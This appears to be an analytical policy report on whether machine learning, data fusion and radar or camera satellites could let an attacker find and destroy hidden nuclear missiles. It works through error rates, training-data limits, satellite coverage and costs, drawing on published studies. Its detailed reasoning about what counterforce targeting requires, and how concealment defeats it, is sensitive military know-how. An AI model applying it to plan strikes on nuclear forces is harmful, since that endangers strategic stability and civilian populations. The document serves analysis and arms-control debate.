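# How AI-enabled sensing and data fusion could weaken nuclear second-strike forces and strategic warning

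## What keeps a nuclear retaliatory force safe, and what is strategic warning?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. An enemy who could destroy all of those weapons in a surprise attack would have little reason to fear them, so nuclear-armed states spend heavily to ensure that part of their arsenal would survive a first strike. A state's second-strike force consists of the weapons able to retaliate after an enemy has struck first. Survivability is the likelihood that enough of that force survives a first strike to retaliate.

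Many of these weapons survive because they are hard to find. Submarines carry some of them under the ocean, and heavy vehicles carry others along back roads and into tunnels. Hiding them seemed reliable for decades, but it looks less so now that companies launch satellites by the hundred and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) can search the images far faster than human analysts can.

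Second-strike forces produce a standoff called mutual assured destruction. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, define it as the situation in which each side recognises that both could inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Their test of stability comes from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that the balance holds only when "neither, in striking first, can destroy the other's ability to strike back".

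How much of a nuclear force has to survive is less settled than these definitions suggest. Sisson (2021), in *Anticipating the Effects of Emerging Technologies on Nuclear Deterrence*, counts a second strike as sufficient if a state can land any nuclear weapon on the attacker's territory. By that standard, an attacker has to stop every weapon. Someone who thinks a leader might accept the loss of one city will want more weapons to survive, and will start to worry about better sensors much sooner.

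A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce strike that leaves the enemy too little to retaliate with. Neither requires nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India hit Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026) judge in *World nuclear forces* that those bases have nuclear missions. Both governments took care to keep that conflict conventional.

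### Four ways to survive

A silo is a vertical shaft of reinforced concrete with a heavy lid and a missile inside. A country cannot hide a silo for long. Analysts using commercial satellite images have counted 120 silos in a desert field at Yumen, China, and 110 in another at Hami. Hardening protects the missile only if incoming warheads miss by a wide enough margin, and warheads have become much more accurate since the first silos.

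Silos still force an attacker to use many warheads. The United States has 400 missiles in silos, each now carrying a single warhead. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each, to allow for duds and misses, would use 800 warheads to destroy 400. For comparison, Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on all its land-based missiles. The exchange looks much better for the attacker when missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile could destroy the contents of up to ten silos, which pressures the defender to fire early.

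Having many silos also protects a force, because an attacker needs more warheads to destroy it. China's three new fields hold 320 silos, spaced about three kilometres apart, too far for an attacker to rely on one warhead to destroy two. The Pentagon believes that more than 100 of them now contain missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, though they allow that it may have happened unseen. An attacker who cannot tell full silos from empty ones has to aim at all of them.

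Movement protects nuclear missiles by keeping their location uncertain, rather than by shielding them with concrete. A mobile launcher (also a transporter-erector-launcher, or TEL) is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. A ballistic missile submarine, or SSBN, is nuclear-powered and carries long-range nuclear missiles. An attacker who spots either one must also keep track of it until the weapon arrives, as Horowitz and colleagues point out. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour and the strike lands an hour later. By then the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres, except where the road network rules it out.

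Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack and before it lands. It makes even an exposed silo useful, since the missile leaves before the enemy warhead arrives. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia keeps the missiles in its silos and aboard its submarines ready to launch within minutes. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. China may be acquiring the same option, which the Pentagon calls an "early warning counterstrike". In a Chinese exercise in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes, and its commander ordered an immediate launch instead of the usual evacuation. The account of the drill does not make clear whether the battalion had a nuclear role, and Kristensen and colleagues do not take such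 evidence as proof of a changed posture. The drawback of launch on warning is that a leader has only minutes to decide, on sensor data alone, and cannot call a ballistic missile back.

Bombers fit this scheme badly. A parked bomber is unprotected and easy to see, so it survives by taking off before an attack arrives. Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers in June 2025, according to *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table by the same research team.

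### Who relies on what

The figures below are estimates for 2026, mostly compiled by Kristensen and Korda for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The split between silos and vehicles comes from adding up the rows of the Russian table and of its counterpart, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The table omits Israel, the ninth nuclear-armed state, which does not acknowledge its arsenal of perhaps 90 warheads.

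| State | Warheads, including stored ones | Land-based missile launchers | Missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | Nuclear-capable aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 126 in silos, 198 mobile | 13 (208) | 60 bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 400, all in silos | 14 (280) | 65 bombers |
| China | 620 | 343 in silos, 132 mobile; also 300 mobile of intermediate range, about a third of them nuclear | 6 (72) | 20 bombers |
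| France | 290 | none | 4 (64) | 50 fighters |
| Britain | 225 | none | 4 (64) | none |
| India | 190 | 88 | 3 (12, short-range) | 48 fighters |
| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | none | 36 fighters |
| North Korea | about 60 | more than 150; full number unknown | none operational | none listed |

For Russia and the United States, the warhead column includes shorter-range weapons, but the other columns leave out the launchers for those weapons. *Current status*, an independent tally of Russian forces, also lists 198 mobile missiles, as the table does, but only 112 in silos. The North Korean row is the least certain. South Korea's defence minister told lawmakers in August 2026 that the North had 80 to 120 warheads, according to a Reuters report that the Carnegie Endowment relayed.

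The United States relies mainly on submarines, which carry about 970 of its roughly 1,670 deployed long-range warheads, and it has no mobile launchers on land. Russia has about half its deployed long-range warheads on land-based missiles, some in silos and some on vehicles, and most of the rest on submarines. Mobile launchers account for about 360 of China's 620 warheads, although nearly all of those warheads are kept in storage in peacetime. India, Pakistan and North Korea put most of their land-based missiles on vehicles.

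If concealment failed everywhere at once, Britain would lose the most. It has no silos or nuclear-armed aircraft, and it relies on always having one submarine at sea, with about 40 warheads aboard. Submarines in port are stationary targets, so an enemy that could track the one at sea could locate Britain's whole second-strike force. France is nearly as exposed, with about 240 of its 290 warheads assigned to submarines and the rest to fighters that need airfields or an aircraft carrier.

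The risk of losing every weapon is greater for a small force. Suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying any given launcher, independently of the others. Of China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles, six or seven would survive on average, and the chance that none would is 0.95 to the power of 132, or roughly one in 900. For a single submarine, the chance that nothing survives is 95 per cent. The estimate for the missiles depends heavily on the assumption of independence, however. A breakthrough that defeated one kind of camouflage could expose every launcher that used it, and having more launchers would then help far less.

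Britain has the most to lose, but other countries would probably be affected sooner. Sisson expects hiding on land to become steadily harder and the oceans to become easier to search only eventually, so submarines would gain in value for some time. If that order is right, North Korea would be threatened first. It has few warheads, no operational missile submarine, and a territory slightly smaller than England in which to move its launchers. Pakistan has more room but also has no operational missile submarine, and it stores its warheads apart from the launchers, which gives an attacker another set of targets. The United States and Russia would suffer least, because they would still have their silos and the option of launching the missiles in them on warning of an attack. China would get the same protection from the silos it is building and its new early-warning satellites.

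### Two kinds of warning

Strategic warning is evidence, hours to months ahead, that an enemy is preparing to attack, such as unusual numbers of submarines leaving port or crews moving warheads out of storage. Tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way, minutes before impact. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) explains that satellites provide tactical warning by using infrared sensors to detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile. According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes, after which ground radars can probably confirm the detection. Russia and the United States likewise require two independent kinds of detection before they authorise a retaliatory launch.

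Whether tactical or strategic warning matters more to a state depends on how it keeps its weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American, and these can be launched on tactical warning. A state like Pakistan, which keeps its warheads in storage, needs strategic warning to have time to mount them on missiles and move the launchers out of their garrisons. China has long relied on strategic warning in the same way. Analysts describe six stages of alert there, from everyday readiness through preparations at the missile bases to a formal launch order, with each stage requiring firmer intelligence than the last. Kristensen and colleagues find the arrangement reasonable because a nuclear attack would most likely follow a period of rising tension, or even a conventional war.

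Much strategic warning comes from remote sensing, or observing objects from a distance with cameras, radar, radio receivers or sonar. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) uses its own motion to make detailed images day or night and through cloud. Moving-target radar (GMTI) detects moving vehicles by the shift they cause in the echo's frequency. Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is where.

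The same satellite image can be used for both strategic warning and targeting. If an image taken during a crisis shows thirty mobile launchers parked in their garrison, a government that fears attack will find it reassuring, because a rival about to start a nuclear war would probably have dispersed them by then. But the image also shows a government considering a counterforce strike where to find thirty targets. If the launchers' owner fears such a strike and disperses them, the next satellite pass will show them leaving the garrison, which is also what preparation for an attack would look like.

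Warning stability is the condition in which the warning each side receives neither leads it to believe falsely in an attack nor rewards it for acting early. Better sensors can make a state less likely to imagine an attack, but they may also show it an opportunity to strike first, and its rival knows this. Some improvements carry less of that risk. Fetter and Sankaran expect large satellite constellations in low orbit to replace the few early-warning satellites now in high orbits, which would make tactical warning harder for an enemy to disable. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that a larger arsenal could also make China's leaders less anxious about survival and less likely to overreact.

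Analysts disagree about whether new sensors endanger second-strike forces. One school, whose best-known statement is a 2017 article by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, holds that improved accuracy has negated hardening and that improved sensing is now eroding concealment. Sisson takes a similar view, at least about the trend. The other school holds that hiding remains easier than finding. Kristensen and colleagues write that with launchers in tunnels across vast mountain regions, even a large nuclear power could not stop China from retaliating with some of its missiles. Horowitz and colleagues accept that machine learning could in principle help locate launchers, but stress that a disarming strike needs their locations in real time. Fetter and Sankaran think the technology helps both the searcher and the hider, since it also offers new means of deception. The two schools are partly answering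 different questions. Each launcher could be easier to find than it was ten years ago even if no attacker could find all of them in the same half hour. The danger from easier detection depends on how many surviving weapons are needed to deter an attack, and on whether an attacker can track enough launchers at once, for long enough to hit them.

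## How do machine learning and data fusion find hidden forces, and how accurate must they be?

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to collect data on the area, detect an object there, identify it as a launcher, locate it precisely, follow it if it moves, pass its position to a weapon, strike it and confirm the result. The US Air Force calls its version of this chain "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess". Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes the Air Force's goal of using AI to hit 1,000 targets an hour. The attacker must act quickly because a launcher may drive off at any minute, but a disarming strike also requires far more accuracy than ordinary targeting.

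### From sensor to strike

Machine learning matters more for interpreting sensor data than for collecting it. Satellites, aircraft and drones gather photographs, radar images and radio signals, which are of little use until someone finds the launchers in them. In a well-known estimate, Lieber and Press calculated that eight radar drones, backed by 20 satellites, could continuously watch about 97 per cent of North Korea's road network. Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, criticises the estimate for assuming that the attacker recognises every launcher the sensors pick up.

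Recognising launchers requires detection and identification, the tasks for which machine learning is most used. One method, change detection, lines up two images of the same place and marks the differences, such as a newly opened garage door. Fetter and Sankaran describe a Pentagon research effort that trains software to search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea is preparing a launch. Another method, image classification, sorts objects into categories. It usually relies on a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers give it labelled pictures of launchers, buses and trucks, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels. If training goes well, the network will also label new pictures correctly.

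Getting coordinates precise enough for a weapon often takes a second, more detailed observation. A radar satellite can scan a wide area coarsely or hold its beam on one spot for a detailed image. Software can therefore use one sensor's report to point another, which is called cueing. If moving-target radar detects a heavy vehicle leaving a garrison at night, the software can order a detailed radar image of the next junction and check for military radio traffic nearby.

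To follow a mobile missile launcher between sightings, an intelligence service must guess where it will go next. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Yale emeritus professor Bracken (2026) argues that AI now makes it possible to track mobile targets by combining data from hacked phones, other cyber intrusions, cameras, satellites and drones. Bracken compares this to the phone apps offered by American car insurers, which record speed, routes and the number of left turns. The insurer uses these data to build a "behavioral life pattern" and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. An intelligence service could similarly learn how often a missile unit leaves its garrison, which roads it prefers and which support vehicles go with it. It could then search a few likely places instead of the whole country.

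The comparison makes the attacker's task look easier than it is. Customers install the insurer's app to get a discount, and the insurer gets data on their driving every day. A missile unit has good reason to leave its phones behind, and it may spend most of the year in its garrison. Fetter and Sankaran point out that states may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime, so a pattern learned from exercises could fail in a war.

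AI has sped up the next two steps, passing on the target and planning the strike. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System fuses more than 179 data feeds and can process about 5,000 targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), though its users have less and less chance to cross-check them. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* adds that some of the AI plans would not have worked.

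The attacker uses confirmation to decide whether to shoot again. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey, which Loss quotes, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed even one. Most or all of the objects the aircraft hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers on the sensors.

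### How many false targets?

Suppose a country hides 100 launchers among 1,000,000 similar vehicles. The million is high but not absurd, since Fetter and Sankaran put the number of semi-trucks on Soviet highways in the 1980s at hundreds of thousands. Suppose a sensor and its software flag 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other vehicles. They will flag 95 launchers and about 10,000 harmless vehicles, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged vehicles will be a launcher.

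The attacker can check those 10,095 vehicles with a second sensor that flags 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of other vehicles. If the two sensors' errors are independent, about 86 launchers and 100 other vehicles remain. Data fusion has cut the number of false targets from 10,000 to 100, but raised the number of missed launchers from five to 14. The attacker can choose a different rule for combining the sensors to miss fewer launchers, but that would leave more false targets.

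| Rule for treating a vehicle as a target | Launchers flagged | Launchers missed | Other vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor flags it | 95 | 5 | about 10,000 |
| First and second sensors both flag it | about 86 | about 14 | about 100 |
| Both flag it, and so does a third sensor like the second | 77 | 23 | 1 |
| Either of the first two sensors flags it | 99 or 100 | 1 or none | about 19,900 |

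An attacker with plenty of weapons could strike all 186 vehicles that both sensors flag. The rule that misses almost nothing flags 20,000, which is too many to strike, so it is useful only if someone can shorten the list. Human analysts could do some of that. At one minute per picture, 200 analysts would need about 50 minutes to check the 10,095 vehicles that the first sensor flags, and a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would be more than 30 kilometres away by then.

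The large gain from a second sensor depends on the two sensors making mistakes independently. In 1991, according to the survey, both could make the same mistake because the tanker trucks matched the launchers in infrared and radar, even though these work on different physical principles. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 harmless vehicles flagged by the first sensor are such tankers and that the second sensor flags all of them. It still removes 99 per cent of the other 9,000, but the attacker is left with about 1,090 false targets instead of 100. If the second sensor repeats every one of the first sensor's mistakes, all 10,000 false targets stay on the list, and the only effect of the extra check is to lose nine or ten launchers. An enemy may create such look-alikes on purpose, but Iraq's oil industry already had many of them in ordinary use.

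A much lower false-positive rate would also help, but Fetter and Sankaran calculate that even a rate of 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one. Their figure implies about a million look-alikes per launcher, a hundred times as many as in the example here, where the same rate would produce about 100 false targets in all, or roughly one per launcher. For China's 132 mobile intercontinental missiles, it would imply 132 million look-alikes, which is hard to believe unless the count includes ordinary cars or the software examines the same trucks many times. Repeated examination is plausible, because an attacker might watch a country for weeks, and the software could make new errors on every pass. Because the number of false targets depends on the number of look-alikes, software that is useless in a country with many heavy trucks might be adequate in one with few,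 such as North Korea.

### How many launchers can the attacker miss?

Missing a launcher is worse for an attacker than striking a false target, because the surviving launcher could destroy a city, while a false target only wastes a weapon. An attacker who has a 0.95 probability of destroying each of 100 launchers will leave five on average and has only a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 0.99, that chance rises to 37 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.999 for each launcher.

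That probability covers every step up to and including the strike. If each of seven steps works 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all seven work is 0.99 to the power of 7, or about 0.93, so about seven of the 100 launchers would survive on average. If both sensors had to agree, the attacker would already have missed 14 launchers before firing. The attacker also has to know how many launchers there are, because any that are not on its list would survive even if it destroyed all 100 that are.

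These calculations assume that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others'. If failures are shared, the average number of survivors can stay the same while the chance of destroying every launcher changes greatly. Suppose the launchers move in ten groups of ten, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding each whole group and otherwise misses it entirely. Five launchers still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 0.95 to the power of 10, or 60 per cent. In the extreme case, a single weakness, such as a broken code, exposes either all 100 launchers or none. The attacker then has a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 5 per cent chance of facing the entire force. The defender therefore has a reason to vary how its units hide, even if some methods are slightly worse than the best one.

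A single intelligence success could have a similar effect. Suppose a spy obtains the plan showing where each unit will disperse, raising the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher from 95 to 99.9 per cent. The chance that none survives rises from 0.6 to 90 per cent. But an outdated or planted copy of the plan would mislead the attacker about every launcher at once.

Loss and Johnson (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, maintained that AI could not make a disarming strike feasible, because the prospect of even one surviving warhead would make any leader hesitate. Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied that they had judged image recognition in isolation, whereas a real attacker would also have spies, other sensors and human analysts who know how the enemy operates. An attacker who can wait needs to find every launcher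 only during a brief "window of opportunity", not every day. Kallenborn's argument holds to the extent that failures share causes, since the odds of missing no launchers could then be tiny in most weeks and high in one. But the attacker must also recognise that week when it comes, which requires software that accurately estimates its own reliability.

### An Air Force test

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes a US Air Force test in which experimental target-recognition software failed on data unlike its training data. Engineers trained the program on one sensor's slanted views of a lone surface-to-surface missile. They then tested it with a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead, and the program had to find several missiles. The program was right perhaps 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90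 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the engineers' choice of training data and still wanted the Air Force to pursue the technology.

Data fusion compounds misplaced confidence. Suppose that planners start from even odds that a vehicle is a target rather than a truck, and two programs separately flag it as a target with 90 per cent confidence. The standard rule for combining independent evidence multiplies the two odds of 9 to 1, giving 81 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent certainty. If each report really deserved only 25 per cent confidence, the odds would be 1 to 3 for each and 1 to 9 together, so the chance that the vehicle was a target would be only 10 per cent.

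The account does not give the number of images or the type of missile, so the test cannot show how often such failures occur. The test also took place five years ago, but the apparent cause of the failure, a change of sensor and viewing angle, is still a problem in newer software.

### The shortage of training images

Loss and Johnson argued that software would struggle to find an enemy's missile launchers because photographs of them are rare, while those of commercial trucks are abundant. Training rewards overall accuracy, so a network that sees few launchers can score well by almost never identifying one. If 100 of a million vehicles were launchers, software that labelled every vehicle harmless would be right 99.99 per cent of the time but find no launchers. Engineers could add synthetic pictures made by altering real photographs of launchers. Loss and Johnson expected this to reduce misses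 but increase false positives, because the software would also flag trucks that resembled the synthetic launchers.

They also noted that nobody can test a disarming strike on the real enemy beforehand. Fetter and Sankaran give the example of the American Patriot missile-defence system, which failed in 1991 against Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight, something its designers had not expected. The system needed eleven software modifications to work against them. A conventional war lasting weeks allowed time for corrections, but a strike meant to disarm a nuclear power in an hour would not.

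Engineers have since made good progress on the shortage of images. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained networks only on simulated radar images. They used two programs to simulate how radar waves reflect off downloaded 3D models of ten vehicles, including tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. The networks correctly identified almost 88 per cent of real radar images from MSTAR, a public American collection from the 1990s. Earlier attempts using only simulated images had reached about 65 and 71 per cent.

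Simulated images had done poorly because every simulator simplifies the physics, and a network trained on its output does not learn to handle the full variety of real images. The team combined two simulators, hoping their errors would partly cancel out. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) reached 86 per cent in a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, using one of the simulators, which made 21,600 images in under ten minutes on a single graphics card. Radar waves also bounce between a vehicle and the ground, and the team found that ignoring differences in the ground could lower the score by more than four percentage points. Training on 648,000 images with varied ground surfaces raised the score to 87 per cent.

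An attacker with a decent 3D model of a launcher could therefore do without thousands of real photographs, which removes much of Loss and Johnson's premise. Their worry about false positives remains, because every test image contained one of the ten vehicles the networks had learned, so the tests did not show whether the software could reject other vehicles, such as milk lorries. If the 87 per cent score carried over to launchers, 13 in 100 would still go unidentified.

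Results on real images can also be misleading, in a way that bears on the Air Force test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network that identified 99 per cent of the MSTAR test images. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the vehicle, and left only a thin frame of surrounding ground. A network trained and tested on these frames learned to recognise the ground, and still named the missing vehicle 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Camus and colleagues randomised the background in their simulated images, so their lower scores are probably a better measure of vehicle recognition.

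Shaya repeated the exercise with ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger collection of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network that was 97 per cent accurate in the places where it had trained was only 23 per cent accurate in new ones. In a separate test, Shaya varied the radar's downward angle. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Telling 40 car, bus and truck models apart is probably harder than spotting a launcher for an intercontinental missile, which is much bigger than most trucks. The scores may therefore not apply to launchers, but accuracy would probably still drop steeply in unfamiliar conditions.

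Another of Shaya's results applies directly to rare vehicles. At a 45-degree gap, networks recognised 22.4 per cent of images when they had been trained on no vehicle type from the test angle. When they had been trained on most types from that angle, they recognised only 9 per cent of images of the remaining types and usually misclassified them as one of the types included from that angle. An intelligence service is likely to have pictures of common trucks from every direction but pictures of a secretive enemy's launcher from only a few, so its software might label the launcher a truck. Loss and Johnson had predicted such misses but attributed them to the number of images and did not discuss angles.

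### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad range of data, much of it unlabelled, so that users can adapt it to a particular task with few examples. It was doubtful at first whether this would work for radar images, because the web pictures used to train most such models include hardly any. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (2025) found that further training on unlabelled radar images was a promising remedy. *SAMBA* (2026) describes a model designed for radar, which outperformed competing models on most measures across seven sets of images. In Shaya's tests, a different radar model still did poorly in new places. It scored 17 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and it relied even more on the background. The official ATRNet-STAR results put the radar model ahead, but both scored below 20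 per cent.

Some models can now search ordinary satellite and aerial photographs for objects described in a written request. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that can look for a kind of object it never saw in training, and reports that "tens of annotated examples" improve it further. If the same were true for launchers, the shortage of launcher pictures for training would matter much less.

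Similar models have so far done badly in independent tests when given no examples. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five of them on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories to search for. The best had an F1 score of 27.6 per cent, a measure that combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are right. About 69 per cent of that model's detections appear to have been wrong. Scores improved 15-fold when the models had to choose among about three categories instead of 80, which suggests that they confused objects more than they overlooked them. A hunt for launchers would need only a few categories, but they would include vehicles that look much alike. Results were also poor in *OVEarth-Bench* (2026), where the leading model for searches by category name, Rex-Omni, found 29 per cent of the objects, and 21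 per cent of its detections were right.

*Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery* (2021) found that synthetic training images helped most when engineers mixed them with some real ones, which an intelligence service may have been collecting for years. Kallenborn notes that outsiders cannot judge how good such collections are. Governments keep them secret because an enemy who knew their contents would change how its forces behave.

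## Can satellites keep mobile missile launchers in view long enough to destroy them?

Even perfect recognition software cannot find a mobile launcher without a recent image of the right place, and an attacker has to keep getting such images until a weapon arrives. This is difficult from low orbit because each satellite passes over a country in minutes and spends most of its time elsewhere.

### Cameras, radars and radio receivers

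Camera images are the easiest to interpret. In 2024 the American company Planet had 21 camera satellites called SkySats, which could make out details half a metre across. According to Fetter and Sankaran, they could photograph a given spot about six times a day, and Planet planned to raise that to as many as 30. But cameras need daylight and a mostly clear sky, and over land they have both only about 30 per cent of the time.

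An attacker who needs to see several places at once has much worse odds. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather records for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases and found conditions usable for photography at all four in only 64 of 8,760 hours. They conclude that even continuous photography from space should not seriously threaten a nuclear force. Photographs are still useful for mapping garrisons and tunnel entrances, which do not move.

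Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud, though heavy rain or snow can spoil the image. The finer the resolution, the less area it can cover. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) estimated that one possible nine-satellite constellation for the US military could image about 600,000 square kilometres a day around North Korea at a resolution of one metre, but only 5,500 at a tenth of a metre. SAR works best on parked launchers because it builds up each image over a short period on the assumption that the scene is still. A moving vehicle comes out blurred or in the wrong place.

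An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that radar and camera satellites can together provide almost constant surveillance, with the radar cueing the camera. But at the average Fetter and Sankaran give, the camera would have no usable view about seven times in ten.

Moving-target radar is the natural tool for following a launcher on the road, but it has trouble detecting slow vehicles. It detects motion from the frequency of the radar echo, which rises when an object approaches and falls when it recedes. Relative to a satellite, the ground moves at about 24,000 kilometres an hour, and a launcher driving at 40 differs from that only slightly. Because the radar beam has some width, it hits the ground at slightly different angles, which spreads the ground's echo over a range of frequencies. A slow vehicle's echo falls inside that range and is lost among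 the reflections from fields and buildings. A larger antenna helps by narrowing the beam, which reduces the spread.

The radar can measure only motion towards or away from it, so a launcher crossing the beam at a right angle is as hard to pick out as a parked one. When a launcher stops, the attacker has to find it again in a SAR image and work out that the stationary object is the vehicle that had been moving.

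Whether satellites detect a moving vehicle can depend heavily on its speed. Using cautious assumptions about signal processing, the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the largest constellation it considered, of 21 satellites, could detect a vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour in North Korea 43 per cent of the time, but one moving at 18 kilometres an hour no more than 7 per cent of the time. If the processing worked as well as theory allows, the figure was about 64 per cent at either speed. Since then, the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected passenger vehicles moving as slowly as 8 kilometres an hour, though a demonstration is much easier than searching a country for launchers.

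Satellites can use radio interception to locate a launcher only when it transmits. Several satellites pick up the same signal, and software compares their recordings to work out where it came from. A crew can avoid being located this way by using landlines or very short bursts, or by listening for orders without replying. But a crew that never replies cannot confirm that it received an order, and its commanders may not know whether it is still alive.

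### What constant coverage costs

The 21-satellite constellation would have cost $66 billion to $94 billion in 2007 dollars, including 20 years of operation. Even with the best signal processing, it would have left a moving target in North Korea out of view more than a third of the time.

The satellite radar would also have lost most targets quickly. The Congressional Budget Office simulated a vehicle driving at 36 kilometres an hour, with one to four similar vehicles for every two square kilometres. On average, the radar tracked the right vehicle for only one to four minutes. Antennas two and a half times as large raised the average to five or six minutes, which is still probably too short for a strike aircraft to reach the area and find the target.

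After a five-minute gap, the vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of 28 square kilometres, among 14 to 57 others like it. The simulation had vehicles move at random, but real launchers follow roads, and their radar echoes may differ from those of ordinary trucks. The office acknowledged that better software could use both the roads and the echoes. Machine learning is well suited to this, so a system built today could probably track launchers for longer than the simulation did.

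The study also estimated how many satellites it would take to find a launcher in North Korea that had just fired. Infrared satellites would detect the missile's exhaust, and the radars would then have three or four minutes to find the launcher before its crew packed up and drove off. A 95 per cent chance of finding it in time required 35 to 50 satellites. This is easier than a disarming strike, which has to destroy launchers before they can reveal their positions by firing. The attacker would also have to destroy the whole force at once. A research proposal reproduced in the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* criticises the debate for overlooking this and picturing a single sensor following a single target.

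*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at MIT, models attacks on the mobile forces of a nuclear peer and of a weaker power. MacDonald found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, and that the whole system would cost a few hundred billion dollars. MacDonald also found that several countermeasures were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles.

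Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The large ones in the 2007 study cost about $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE has launched 18 satellites that weigh 85 kilograms each, cost $5 million to $10 million to build, and have a resolution as fine as a quarter of a metre. Launching one would cost about $130,000 at the $1,500 per kilogram that Fetter and Sankaran give for SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket.

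However, the small satellites also search much more slowly. The area a radar can search in a given time depends on its transmitting power multiplied by the size of its antenna, and Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this product is roughly 100 times smaller for the small satellites than for the large ones. Since each small satellite costs 100 to 200 times less, using them at most halves the cost of searching a given area, before adjusting for inflation.

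The main advantage of small satellites is that there can be many of them, so one is overhead more often. This matters most for following launchers the attacker has already found. One of the large radars could monitor between about 7,000 and 12,000 square kilometres if it checked each spot every ten seconds. A small satellite with a hundredth of that coverage could monitor 70 to 120 square kilometres, or roughly a ten-by-ten-kilometre box around one launcher. Its actual coverage would be smaller, because a small antenna is worse at distinguishing slow vehicles from the ground.

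Finding the launchers in the first place would take far more satellites. Monitoring a tenth of China at that rate would require at least 80 of the large radars overhead at once, or 8,000 small ones. The full constellation would have to be larger still, because most satellites in low orbit are elsewhere in the world at any given time. Fetter and Sankaran write that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface. That is plausible if persistent coverage means an image every few minutes, but much less so if it means following every heavy vehicle in a large country.

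Sending radar data from satellites to the ground quickly is easier than it used to be. The Congressional Budget Office expected a radar scanning a wide area for moving vehicles to produce about 18 billion bits of data a second. Some of the results would have taken two to seven minutes to reach the ground, even with the fast relay satellites then planned. A single Starlink communications satellite can now carry 20 billion bits a second and costs about $250,000.

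### What is in orbit and on order

The United States is buying satellites to track moving vehicles on the ground. *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission* (Albon, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the Space Force planned to launch the first of them over the following year. Defense Daily's *Space GMTI Partially Moves To Procurement Funding Account* describes a constellation that the Space Force is working on with the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. For fiscal 2026 the Space Force asked for more than $1 billion in research money. Congress cut that to $719 million and moved about $190 million into buying satellites, most of it classified.

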